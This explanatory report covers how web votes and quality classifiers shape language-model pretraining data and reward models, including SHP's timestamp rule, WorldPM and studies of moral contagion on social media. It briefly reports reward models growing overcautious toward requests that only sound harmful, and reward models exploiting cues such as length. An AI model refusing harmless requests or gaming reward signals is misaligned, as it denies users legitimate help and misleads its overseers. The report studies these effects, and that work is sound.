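The Allen Institute for AI has moved toward this method. For Dolma's web pages, Soldaini and colleagues avoided classifiers of this kind and used simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that did not end in punctuation. The institute then filtered the training data for OLMo 2 with the DataComp-LM classifier, according to *Gaperon*. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it trained a new classifier, again with ExplainLikeImFive and OpenHermes among the positive examples, and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. It used this classifier to sort web pages into 20 quality levels within each of 24 topics. Votes now play a smaller part because the upvoted answers are one of four sources of positive examples.

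Other developers use the original classifier mainly as a baseline to improve on. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares filters by the average test score of the resulting models. A classifier trained on OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive reached 51.4%, while BETR, which ranks pages by their similarity to test questions, reached 53.8%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a classifier trained on several hundred thousand documents that the developers had labeled directly for quality. It was 1.35 times as efficient as the DataComp-LM classifier, so a model needed about 26% less computing power to reach the same result on general web text.

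Researchers also still use the DataComp-LM classifier. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (October 2026) uses it and nine other classifiers to score about 3 million documents from 532,628 web hosts, to study which hosts are worth collecting text from. The paper defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page is for training, and warns that this is only a proxy for test performance.

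These examples come from developers who publish their methods. Soldaini and colleagues point out that companies rarely describe the training data of their commercial models in detail, so outsiders can't tell how many companies use votes this way.

### What the classifiers select

A classifier can learn any regular difference between its positive and negative examples, including ones its developer never considered. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated, urban area. Its ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary awards. Soldaini and colleagues cite this work when they argue that "quality filter" is a misleading name, because such filters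 select text by inherently ideological criteria.

Lucy and colleagues (2024) studied a broader sample in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million website pages on which people or organizations describe themselves, identified their interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters over the sites. Some of the quality classifiers acted largely as topic filters, removing far more pages on some subjects than on others. Filtering by topic also affects moral language, because some subjects, such as politics and religion, contain more of it. A filter that removes political pages also removes the outrage on them, even if it doesn't select for tone.

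The DataComp-LM classifier appears to respond strongly to format. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes its positive examples as mostly instructions, questions and answers, in contrast to the prose of books and encyclopedias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the same sources gave many well-written, informative documents a 0% chance of being high quality. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text that does not answer a question, as low quality.

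The choice of negative examples helps explain this. A random sample of the web includes many good pages, all of which are labeled "low quality" during training. If news reports are common in that sample and rare among the positive examples, words typical of news reports lower a page's score.

*The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025) also found that filtering with a classifier improved test results but did not necessarily make the trained model better at predicting the trusted set of documents used as the example of high quality. According to the paper, this happens because the classifier also ranks the documents within that set and gives some of them low scores, so the pages it keeps resemble only part of the set.

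*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) separates style from substance by automatically reformatting existing web pages. If a page's facts stay the same but its quality score changes, the classifier is responding to style. The rewriting program makes mistakes, so the paper presents its figures as approximate.

### The likely effect on moral language

These studies examine format, topic, social background and test scores. None reports how filtering changes the amount of moral-emotional language, so any claim about that effect must be inferred from how the classifiers work.

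FastText gives each word and each pair of adjacent words a weight. To score a document, it averages the weights and converts the result to a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(average weight))

Words that are common in the positive examples and rare in the random web pages get high weights. For the DataComp-LM classifier, these are probably words used in explanations, such as "because", "for example" and "imagine". A word like "disgraceful" seldom appears in an answer about why the sky is blue or in an AI assistant's measured replies. If it is more common in the random web pages, its weight will be negative.

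The careful reply about the brother's rent would therefore probably score higher than the denunciation, because it answers the question, gives reasons with "since" and "if", and sounds like advice from an assistant. If so, the DataComp-LM classifier should make condemnation rarer in the training text, whereas critics of vote-based training might expect it to become more common.

But the classifier can't detect careful judgment itself, because it uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. A one-sided reply could contain the same rewarded words as a balanced answer. It could begin, "Refusing was wrong because families have a duty to help each other. For example, imagine that you lost your job." A thoughtful newspaper essay on family duty might score poorly because it doesn't look like an answer to a question.

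The classifier also learns very little about what voters prefer, because it isn't trained to compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same questions. Its negative examples are ordinary web pages, so it learns how ExplainLikeImFive differs from the rest of the web. Bias in the votes can affect the classifier only by changing which answers represent the subreddit. If voters favored slightly more confident answers, the classifier might give slightly more weight to confident wording, but this effect would be hard to distinguish from the community's general style.

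The worry is stronger for classifiers trained on WebText or OpenWebText2, because their positive examples include pages that people shared and upvoted across Reddit, including political commentary and reports of scandalous behavior. If outrage helped those links reach 3 points, and if such pages use more moral-emotional language than the web as a whole, the classifier would give higher scores to pages with that language on other sites too. Both conditions are plausible, but a direct test would require counting moral-emotional words in the same pool of pages before and after filtering.

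### Votes when a system answers

Votes can also affect an AI system's answers without any training, if the system looks up Reddit comments to answer a question. For example, Reddit's search tool, Reddit Answers, retrieves threads from across the site, selects comments and combines them into a single answer with quotations.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers with 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice and support subreddits, including ones about relationships, parenting and law. They submitted each question three times and downloaded the threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments. They then compared the comments Reddit Answers used with others in the same thread, so that differences in topic or popularity between threads could not affect the result.

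A comment's score rank within its thread was the strongest predictor of selection. The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. An increase of one standard deviation in this ranking multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 5% chance to about 13%. Comments with scores of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.53% of those selected.

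Of the comments selected for the AI's answer, 92% replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. The selected comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Early, direct replies also have an advantage in collecting votes.

The audit is observational, so it can't show that Reddit Answers uses the score itself. A comment that answers the question well may attract votes and also match the search better. Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post, and estimated how strong an unmeasured factor such as relevance would have to be to explain the result. The link between score and visibility held up in both checks.

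In the audit, more toxic comments and comments with more negative emotion scored slightly higher than others in the same thread, although Dolma's reason for removing low-scoring comments might suggest the opposite. The effects were tiny, at 0.011 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. If these are effects per standard deviation, as in the main analysis, they equal one to two percentile points. Formal comments also scored higher, while comments based on personal experience scored lower, so voters in these communities did not simply reward anger. The measures did not separate moral condemnation from other negative language.

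The slight advantage of toxic comments did not carry over to Reddit Answers. Toxicity had no overall association with which comments the system selected, and among comments with similar visibility, the more toxic ones were slightly less likely to appear. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the answers it wrote scored 87% lower on toxicity than the comments they quoted. They also contained 14% less language expressing certainty and 17% more hedging.

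Much of the personal testimony disappeared as well. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers. A reader may see "family members should help with rent" where the original commenter had described being evicted. A popular comment's condemnation could likewise become a calm recommendation, which would score better on these measures of tone even if the verdict were just as one-sided.

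## Turning votes into preference labels

A minimum score decides only whether a comment stays in a corpus. A reward model needs labels that say which of two responses is better, and votes can supply them by the million without anyone paying for a single judgment. Developers who build such labels follow some version of these steps:

1. Choose communities where people ask questions and vote on the answers.
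2. Collect the responses to each post, with their scores and posting times.
3. Pair up responses to the same post and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. Drop pairs in which the preferred response may have won only because more people saw it.
5. Drop pairs whose scores are too close, for example by requiring one score to be more than twice the other.
6. Limit the number of pairs from any one post.
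7. Train a reward model on the pairs that remain.

Some developers skip the correction for exposure or the limits on close scores, which can change most of the labels.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The equation that links rewards to labels comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In short form, it is:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

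Here sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Training minimizes the average of a loss, a number that shows how badly a prediction fits its label. For one pair, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeled winner:

loss = −log sigmoid(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

Suppose the model gives the careful reply about the brother's rent a reward of 1.5 and the denunciation 0.5, so it predicts a 73% chance that the careful reply wins. If the careful reply gets more votes, the loss is 0.31. If the denunciation gets more, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the two rewards is 2.7 times as large. Unexpected labels therefore change the model most, even when they result from an accident of timing.

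The size of the win has no effect on this loss. A win by 900 points to 10 counts the same as a win by 11 to 10. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of that name, describes a variant that subtracts a margin from the difference in rewards. The margin is larger when annotators strongly preferred one response, which pushes the reward model to score the two further apart. A developer could set the margin from the ratio of two scores, but a large ratio may come from a difference in exposure, and the margin would then exaggerate that error.

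### The first preference models trained on votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced large-scale training on labels of this kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Comparisons by paid annotators were expensive, so the team added a stage called preference model pretraining. They trained a model first to predict text, then on millions of public comparisons, and finally on a small set of comparisons made for the task at hand.

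| Source | Text labeled as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | The answer with the higher score | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The section after an editor undid suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

For Stack Exchange, the team scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. An answer with 5 upvotes and one with 10 both score 3, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one. The rounding removes many pairs with similar vote counts, but not all, since 10 upvotes give 3 and 11 give 4.

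Each Reddit pair consisted of two comment chains that differed only in the last comment, so both candidates replied to the same text. The paper describes no adjustment for posting time. Without one, the labels would have been biased toward earlier comments, which had more time to collect votes.

Askell and colleagues used about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge who is in the wrong in a personal dispute, because it overlapped with one of their test datasets. They kept r/relationship_advice and r/changemyview, so votes on moral disagreements still shaped some of the labels.

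The extra stage helped most when task-specific data were scarce. With 500 comparisons for the final task, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters. The tests covered summaries, common-sense completions and five ethics datasets, one of which covers whether actions are morally acceptable. Every model also trained on labels from the ethics datasets before testing, so the gain shows that vote data made those labels easier to learn. It is little evidence of what moral views a model would learn from votes alone.

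Two details of the training suggest that the precise order of vote scores was not very useful. The team got better results by converting each ranked pair into separate "good" and "bad" labels, which raised accuracy on later tasks by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on a strict ranking has to unlearn parts of it when a new task ranks things differently. Training on the preference loss alone also carried over poorly, and was often worse than skipping the stage, but the stage helped once the model also had to predict the text of the better response. The team guesses that a model trained only on the preference loss learns trivial cues, such as length.

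### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) to account for the advantage that early comments have in collecting votes. It contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. Each pair has two direct replies to the same post and a label showing which one Reddit users preferred.

The creators chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people usually post to ask something, voters value helpful answers, and answers draw on more than personal experience.

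| Subject | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | askculinary, askbaking | 98,014 | 25% |
| Engineering and natural science | askengineers, askscience, askphysics | 86,440 | 22% |
| Argument and philosophy | changemyview, askphilosophy | 53,238 | 14% |
| Academic life, history and social science | askacademia, askanthropology, askhistorians, asksocialscience | 46,216 | 12% |
| Fictional worlds | asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 9% |
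| Law and employment | legaladvice, askhr | 32,618 | 8% |
| Simple explanations | explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 6% |
| Medicine, pets and cars | askdocs, askvet, askcarguys | 14,416 | 4% |

Most of the moral argument is probably in r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and in r/askphilosophy. A reward model trained on the whole dataset learns from far more votes on subjects such as cooking and engineering than on moral questions.

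A pair also had to pass these rules:

- The post is text rather than a link, dates from before 2023, has a score of at least 10, and is neither edited nor marked as adult content.
- Each comment has a score of at least 2.
- Neither comment comes from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who wrote the post.

Reddit made it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the creators searched for the 25 posts most similar to each of those and collected up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They took at most 50 comments from each post. The sample leans toward popular threads, where exposure varies widely and displayed scores can be large.

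### The timestamp rule

SHP corrects for exposure by comparing posting times, but its dataset card gives two contradictory versions of the rule. The introduction says that a comment is preferred if it was posted after the other one and still has a higher score. The list of selection rules says that the preferred comment was posted *no later than* the other. The data field definitions show that the introduction is right, because "seconds_difference" records how long after the rejected comment the preferred one was posted, and it is never negative.

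The difference matters to anyone who wants to rebuild the dataset. Suppose a post gets four comments:

| Comment | Minutes after the post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 120 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | 180 | 12 |

Four comments form six pairs. A developer using scores alone would label the higher-scoring comment as preferred in all six, while the timestamp rule keeps only the one pair in which the later comment scored higher.

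| Pair | Naive label | Could a head start explain the win? | Timestamp rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 preferred | Yes | Drop |
| 1 and 3 | 1 preferred | Yes | Drop |
| 1 and 4 | 1 preferred | Yes | Drop |
| 2 and 3 | 3 preferred | No | Keep |
| 2 and 4 | 2 preferred | Yes | Drop |
| 3 and 4 | 3 preferred | Yes | Drop |

Comment 3 outscores comment 2 by 90 to 40, a ratio of 2.25, so the pair would also meet a minimum ratio of 2. A programmer who followed the card's list of selection rules literally would instead drop this pair, the only one whose label a head start couldn't explain, and keep the other five.

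The timestamp rule also prevents some wrong labels. In the earlier example, comment A scored 41 with 1,000 readers and comment B scored 29 with only 200, though B's readers liked it more. If A appeared first, naive pairing labels A as preferred. The timestamp rule gives no label, which loses the real preference for B but avoids a false one for A. If 400 readers had seen B, its expected score would be 57, and the rule would correctly label B as preferred.

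The timing rule discards a lot of data. Comment 1 has the highest score in the thread but appears in none of the pairs that the rule keeps. The first comment on a post can never be the preferred one, and the last can never be the rejected one. If people who reply within minutes write differently from people who take an hour, the labels will favor the slower writers' style. *RLHF Workflow*, a 2024 report on training with preferences, filtered SHP and ended up with preferred comments that averaged about twice as many tokens as rejected ones, though the timing rule may not be the reason.

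A comment posted later can still be seen by more people, because Reddit doesn't show comments in the order they arrive. Suppose comment 3 quickly rose to the top and 1,800 people saw it, while comment 2 sank and 600 saw it. Excluding each author's own point, comment 3 earned 89 net votes, or 4.9 per 100 readers, and comment 2 earned 39, or 6.5 per 100. The rule would still label comment 3 as preferred.

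Herding is the most serious remaining problem. The experiments with planted votes showed that a few early upvotes can raise both a comment's position and the score that later readers see, and comparing posting times removes neither effect. A late comment may even need a few lucky upvotes soon after it is posted to overtake an earlier one. Stanford acknowledges that the labels may differ from what users would choose if they voted independently without seeing the scores, and warns in the dataset card that models trained on SHP may not work well in settings that combine people's judgments in another way.

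### Score ratios and caps

Stanford suggests training only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 and using at most five pairs from each post. In a test on r/askculinary, a model trained on this smaller set was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and no worse on the rest.

A ratio is less reliable when both scores are low. Suppose two equally good comments each get three upvotes on average and no downvotes, and readers vote independently. About 15% of the time, one will score more than twice as high as the other by chance, with both reaching SHP's minimum of 2. With an average of 40 upvotes each, this happens less than 1% of the time. A developer who wants reliable labels therefore needs a minimum number of votes as well as a minimum ratio.

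The cap on pairs prevents a few busy threads from dominating the training data. A thread with fifty comments can produce up to 1,225 pairs, and the same popular comment can appear in dozens of them. A reward model may then memorize that comment instead of learning what made it better.

*UltraFeedback* (2023), which describes a preference dataset and a reward model called UltraRM, applied both limits and kept 198,556 SHP pairs. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites the same rule but reports only 93,301 pairs. It also removed noisy examples, but this cut only about 10% of the data across all its sources, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To reproduce a vote-labeled dataset, a developer needs the code or the list of pairs, not just a short description of the rules.

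### What 73% accuracy means

Stanford reports that a model with about 3 billion parameters, trained on all the SHP training data, picks the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of test pairs. Accuracy ranges from 65% to 80% across subreddits, and guessing would give 50%. These figures measure agreement with Reddit's labels, so a prediction that matches a label decided by herding still counts as correct.

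The card lists other limits. The preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual, since most comments cite no sources, though commenters on r/AskHistorians are expected to cite them. The labels are meant to reflect helpfulness, and Stanford recommends a different dataset for reducing harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries. A model trained on one subreddit predicts votes poorly in an unrelated one.

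A reward model's accuracy can fall sharply outside Reddit. *Llama 2* tested SteamSHP-XL, which the SHP team had trained on SHP and on comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness. It matched 75.7% of the labels on SHP, 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness comparisons and 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. One likely reason for the last result, which is worse than chance, is that a model trained to reward helpful answers also rewards answers to requests that an assistant should refuse.

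SteamSHP's choice may also depend on the order of the two comments. *UltraFeedback* found that SteamSHP was right on 71.8% of SHP pairs when the preferred comment came first and 31.4% when it came second, for an average of 51.6%. That average is much lower than the figures from Stanford and Meta, possibly because the evaluations formatted the input differently. Running every comparison in both orders would reveal any order effect.

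### WorldPM and the choice of forum

The largest published test of vote labels comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 800,000 pairs from each of three forums: Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. They randomly sampled two responses to a post with different net votes and labeled the higher one as preferred. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set and measured how often it agreed with the labels in five collections of tests:

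| Training pairs | Chatbot users' choices | Checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

The first column uses choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, and the second uses answers to questions with known solutions. The other columns mix subjects such as chat, code, mathematics and safety.

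The model trained on Stack Exchange votes did better on every test, and the one trained on Reddit votes predicted chatbot users' choices only slightly better than guessing. The gap may be due to something other than how Reddit users vote. The paper describes no correction for posting time, so the Reddit labels probably include many comments that won because they were posted earlier. Stack Exchange also moderates its answers more strictly, and its long explanations resemble a chatbot's answers more than a typical Reddit comment does.

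The subject of the training questions made little difference. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 62.9% on chatbot users' choices, almost the same as the model trained on the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences carry over between subjects. Voters on a mathematics site may reward clear and complete explanations, which help in almost any subject.

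The size of the score difference also had little consistent effect. Training on pairs one or two votes apart gave 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with about 85% for larger differences, but gave the best result on RM-Bench. This seems to contradict Stanford's advice about ratios, but the two teams used different forums, and a difference of two votes can be a ratio of 3 (3 votes to 1) or 1.02 (102 votes to 100).

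### What happened with 15 million pairs

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They counted an asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. The effect of adding data depended on what the test measured:

- **Planted flaws:** Loss fell steadily as training data increased, at every model size. These tests ask a model to reject answers that contain deliberate errors or miss the question.
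- **Known solutions:** The 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on mathematics, code and factual questions. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests.
- **Subjective preferences:** Loss soon stopped falling, or even rose, at all sizes. These labels came from chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4.

The team suspects style explains part of the third result. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. It gradually relied less on length, while some of the subjective judges continued to favor long answers. After the team adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more training data still didn't clearly help. The team did not adjust for emotional or cultural preferences, which would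 matter more on moral questions.

Vote labels were still useful as a starting point. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 careful human comparisons, earlier training on votes raised its agreement with chatbot users from 63.3% to 64.9%. In Alibaba's internal training, a reward model that started from vote data raised the language model's creative-writing score from 73.5 to 78.1 and its coding score from 56.6 to 64.5. Votes can improve a model's results on subjective tasks even though adding more of them doesn't reliably improve agreement with subjective judges.

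### Questions without a checkable answer

On a programming question, a voter who tests a solution and finds a bug can vote it down, so a large set of votes contains some information about which answers work. On the question about the brother's rent, voters can only report their own reactions. They can notice a missing fact, such as the unpaid loan, but no test shows how much that fact should count.

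*WorldPM* gives reason to doubt that more votes would solve this problem. If a reward model trained on 15 million pairs disagrees with a panel about the brother, either the voters or the panel may be biased, or both groups may hold reasonable but different values. More votes of the same kind would measure the voters' preference more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. This is an argument by analogy, because none of the subjective tests focused on moral disputes and the 15 million pairs came from a network mostly devoted to technical subjects.

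The closest tests concerned harmful requests and gave mixed results. On one measure of harmlessness, more training lowered the smallest model's loss but raised the largest model's. The team attributes the increase to growing caution about requests that only sound harmful.

Developers might clean up moral labels with an existing reward model, dropping pairs in which it disagrees with the voters. When Wang and colleagues tried this kind of filtering, it helped a great deal on Quora but only modestly on Stack Exchange. They also trained a model on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs. It consistently preferred the opposite of what the tests rewarded, agreeing with only about 20% of RewardBench labels, so the discarded pairs were evidently not random noise. The filter had selected for the existing reward model's preferences, and on a moral question this would replace the voters' judgment with the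 model's.

Reward models also have the most influence on questions of this kind. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check much of mathematics and code with automatic rules, but still depend on reward models where no such rule exists. They argue that progress there depends more on better ways of collecting and modeling preferences than on additional data.

### Models that have used vote labels

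Meta's Llama 2 is the best-documented example from a major developer. Its pool of 2.9 million comparisons included 1,038,480 from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP, together 38% of the total. *Llama 2* explains that Meta first used public datasets while still collecting its own comparisons, and kept them because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. That 38% overstates the influence of Stack Exchange and SHP, because Meta's own helpfulness comparisons made up half of the final training mix for its helpfulness reward model.

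Several later open reward models used SHP. It supplied 26% of the pairs for UltraRM in 2023 and about 11% of the larger of two training mixtures in *RLHF Workflow* in 2024. The SHP team also released *SHP-2*, which adds Stack Exchange data and extends the dataset to 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas.

Less is known about the largest commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found no information on whether Meta continued to use these public datasets after Llama 2. Alibaba's internal use of *WorldPM* is the clearest recent case from a major developer, though the *WorldPM* paper doesn't establish which released models benefited from it.

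Researchers were still using vote labels in 2026, sometimes on sensitive subjects. *LLUMI* (2026) trained a writing assistant for people who reply to posts in Reddit's mental health communities, on the premise that votes there show which replies members find supportive. It trained the model on 4,390 pairs using direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model and needs no separate reward model. Some pairs compared a popular human comment with a reply from the model being trained, and always labeled the human comment as better. Such pairs can teach the model to sound more like a Reddit user, whether or not that makes its replies more supportive.

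*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models on four SHP subreddits, including r/askphilosophy, and used SteamSHP to judge the results. The training labels and the judge both came from Reddit votes, so a model that learned the voters' biases could score well because of them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models for stories, but its warning also applies here: agreement with a fixed dataset's labels doesn't show that a reward model will judge reliably once the language model produces new responses.

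## Whether votes and shares reward moral performance

Training on votes can spread moral performance only if voters favor it. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter (now X), where researchers have counted moral words in posts and checked how often people shared the posts. Far fewer studies cover votes. Researchers have mostly measured moral language, which a careful writer may also use, rather than moral performance itself.

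### Moral-emotional words and retweets

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about three disputed political topics. They used two existing word lists, one moral and one emotional. The 159 words on both lists, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. Another 329, such as "duty", were only on the moral list, and 819, such as "fear", were only on the emotional list.

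The team then estimated how the number of retweets changed with each additional word of each kind. They adjusted for the author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the account, and any links, pictures or videos.

| Topic | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per purely moral word | Per purely emotional word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | +19% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
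| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | +17% | No clear effect | +15% |
| Climate change | 413,611 | +24% | +4% | +8% |

Each moral-emotional word was associated with 20% more retweets on average. These effects multiply, so three such words predict 1.2³ = 1.73 times as many retweets. At least 70% of the tweets on each topic got no retweets, so the whole pattern comes from a minority of tweets.

Whether outrage spread depended on the topic. In tweets about climate change, each negative moral-emotional word predicted 31% more retweets, while positive ones had no clear effect. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive word predicted 92% more retweets and each negative word 13% fewer. Most tweets about same-sex marriage at the time were favorable, so users may have been sharing moral emotion that matched the prevailing mood.

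Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's politics from the accounts that user followed. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional language increased retweets more among users on the poster's political side than among those on the other side. On same-sex marriage, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the two sides differed.

### The dispute over the evidence

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. They then applied the method to 380,471 tweets on six other topics. They also tested a deliberately absurd idea, that the letters X, Y and Z in a tweet make people share it, to see how easily such data produce a false pattern.

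| Topic | Tweets | Retweets per moral-emotional word | Retweets per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No clear effect | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No clear effect | −11% |

Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets on only two of the six topics. When Burton and colleagues adjusted for follower count and the other factors in the 2017 study, the effect for COVID-19 fell to 1%, which could be due to chance, while the effect for the Mueller report stayed at 27%. The nonsense letters predicted more retweets on four topics. On five of the six, a model using only the letters fit the data better than one using only moral-emotional words.

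Tweet length could help explain this. Longer tweets tend to contain more moral words and more of any given letter, so if people prefer to share longer tweets, both counts will seem to affect sharing. The 2017 study did not adjust for length. Burton and colleagues included it when they reanalyzed the three largest datasets in dozens of ways, varying the adjustments and whether they kept the most-shared tweets. The median effect of a moral-emotional word was about +20% for COVID-19, +11% for the Mueller report and −2% for #MeToo. The median effect of the letters was positive in all three datasets.

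Burton and colleagues accept that moral-emotional language may really help messages spread. They object to drawing that conclusion from correlations in noisy data alone.

Some of their negative results are weak evidence, though. The Women's March sample was so small that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −23% to +38%, a range that includes the original 20%. The election sample contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show how tweets that spread differ from those that nobody shares. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because it comes from a large sample and the effect is in the opposite direction.

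A larger study supports the original finding. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2017 method in a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages and found 15% more shares per moral-emotional word. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, lists the topics covered in the first release of this work, including Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation, the death of George Floyd and the argument over masks.

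The team also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations in total. The average effect was 12% per word, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%. (FORRT's replication database entry, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, gives 13% and an interval of 6% to 20%.) That interval describes the average across studies, so the effect on a single topic can be zero or negative, as it was for #MeToo.

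Pooling studies makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show that moral words cause sharing. If moral words are more common in tweets about dramatic events, and people share news of dramatic events anyway, 27 studies can all contain the same error. Experiments avoid this problem by changing only the wording of a message. Brady and Van Bavel ran five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people and found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made participants more willing to share them. However, the experiments measured intentions rather than actual sharing, and sharing a political message differs from voting on a stranger's advice.

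Word lists are also a crude way to detect moral language. Burton and colleagues checked the 2017 lists against human judgments of moral expression, using a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The lists scored 83% on #MeToo tweets but only 52% on a set containing hate speech.

In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) replaced the lists with a language model's labels and tested all nine topics from the two earlier papers. Moral content predicted more retweets on seven of them, including #MeToo, and had no clear effect on same-sex marriage or the Women's March. It predicted more than three times as many retweets for COVID-19, the Mueller report and gun control.

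Those figures are not comparable with 12% per word, because Cheng and colleagues measured moral content in general, adjusted for moral-emotional language separately, and labelled whole tweets rather than measuring the effect of each additional word. Their comparison with the word lists also seems to mix two measures. The list figures for COVID-19, #MeToo and the Mueller report match Burton and colleagues' results for moral-emotional words, while those for the three original topics match the 2017 results for purely moral words. The language model's labels agreed with human labels 72% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for the lists, so better measurement may explain only part of the difference.

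The effect may also depend on the kind of dispute. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals, but that the effect weakened or even reversed when the issue was how institutions govern. The quarrel over the brother's rent is about individuals, so there is some reason to expect the effect there, although the people in the study were not voting on advice.

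Moral-emotional language probably increases the sharing of political messages modestly on average. The size of the effect depends on the topic, the audience and the method of measurement.

### Views, likes and comments on YouTube

Retweeting a message both signals approval and passes it on. YouTube counts views and likes separately, which partly separates attention from approval. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 397,897 news videos from 2024, 292,136 from seven Korean channels and 105,761 from 16 American ones. They trained a model to recognize moral emotions in each video's title and thumbnail image, then compared its ratings with the numbers of views, likes and comments. They adjusted for channel, video length, month and day of the week.

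The first three rows below show the ratio of each count when the model was certain the emotion was present to the same count when it was certain the emotion was absent. A value of 1 means no difference. The last row divides likes by views and is a rough calculation, because Park and colleagues estimated the two effects separately.

| Count | Condemning, Korea | Condemning, US | Praising, Korea | Praising, US |
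|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1.04 | 1.94 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Likes | 1.16 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Comments | 1.73 | 3.04 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Likes per view | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 1.34 |

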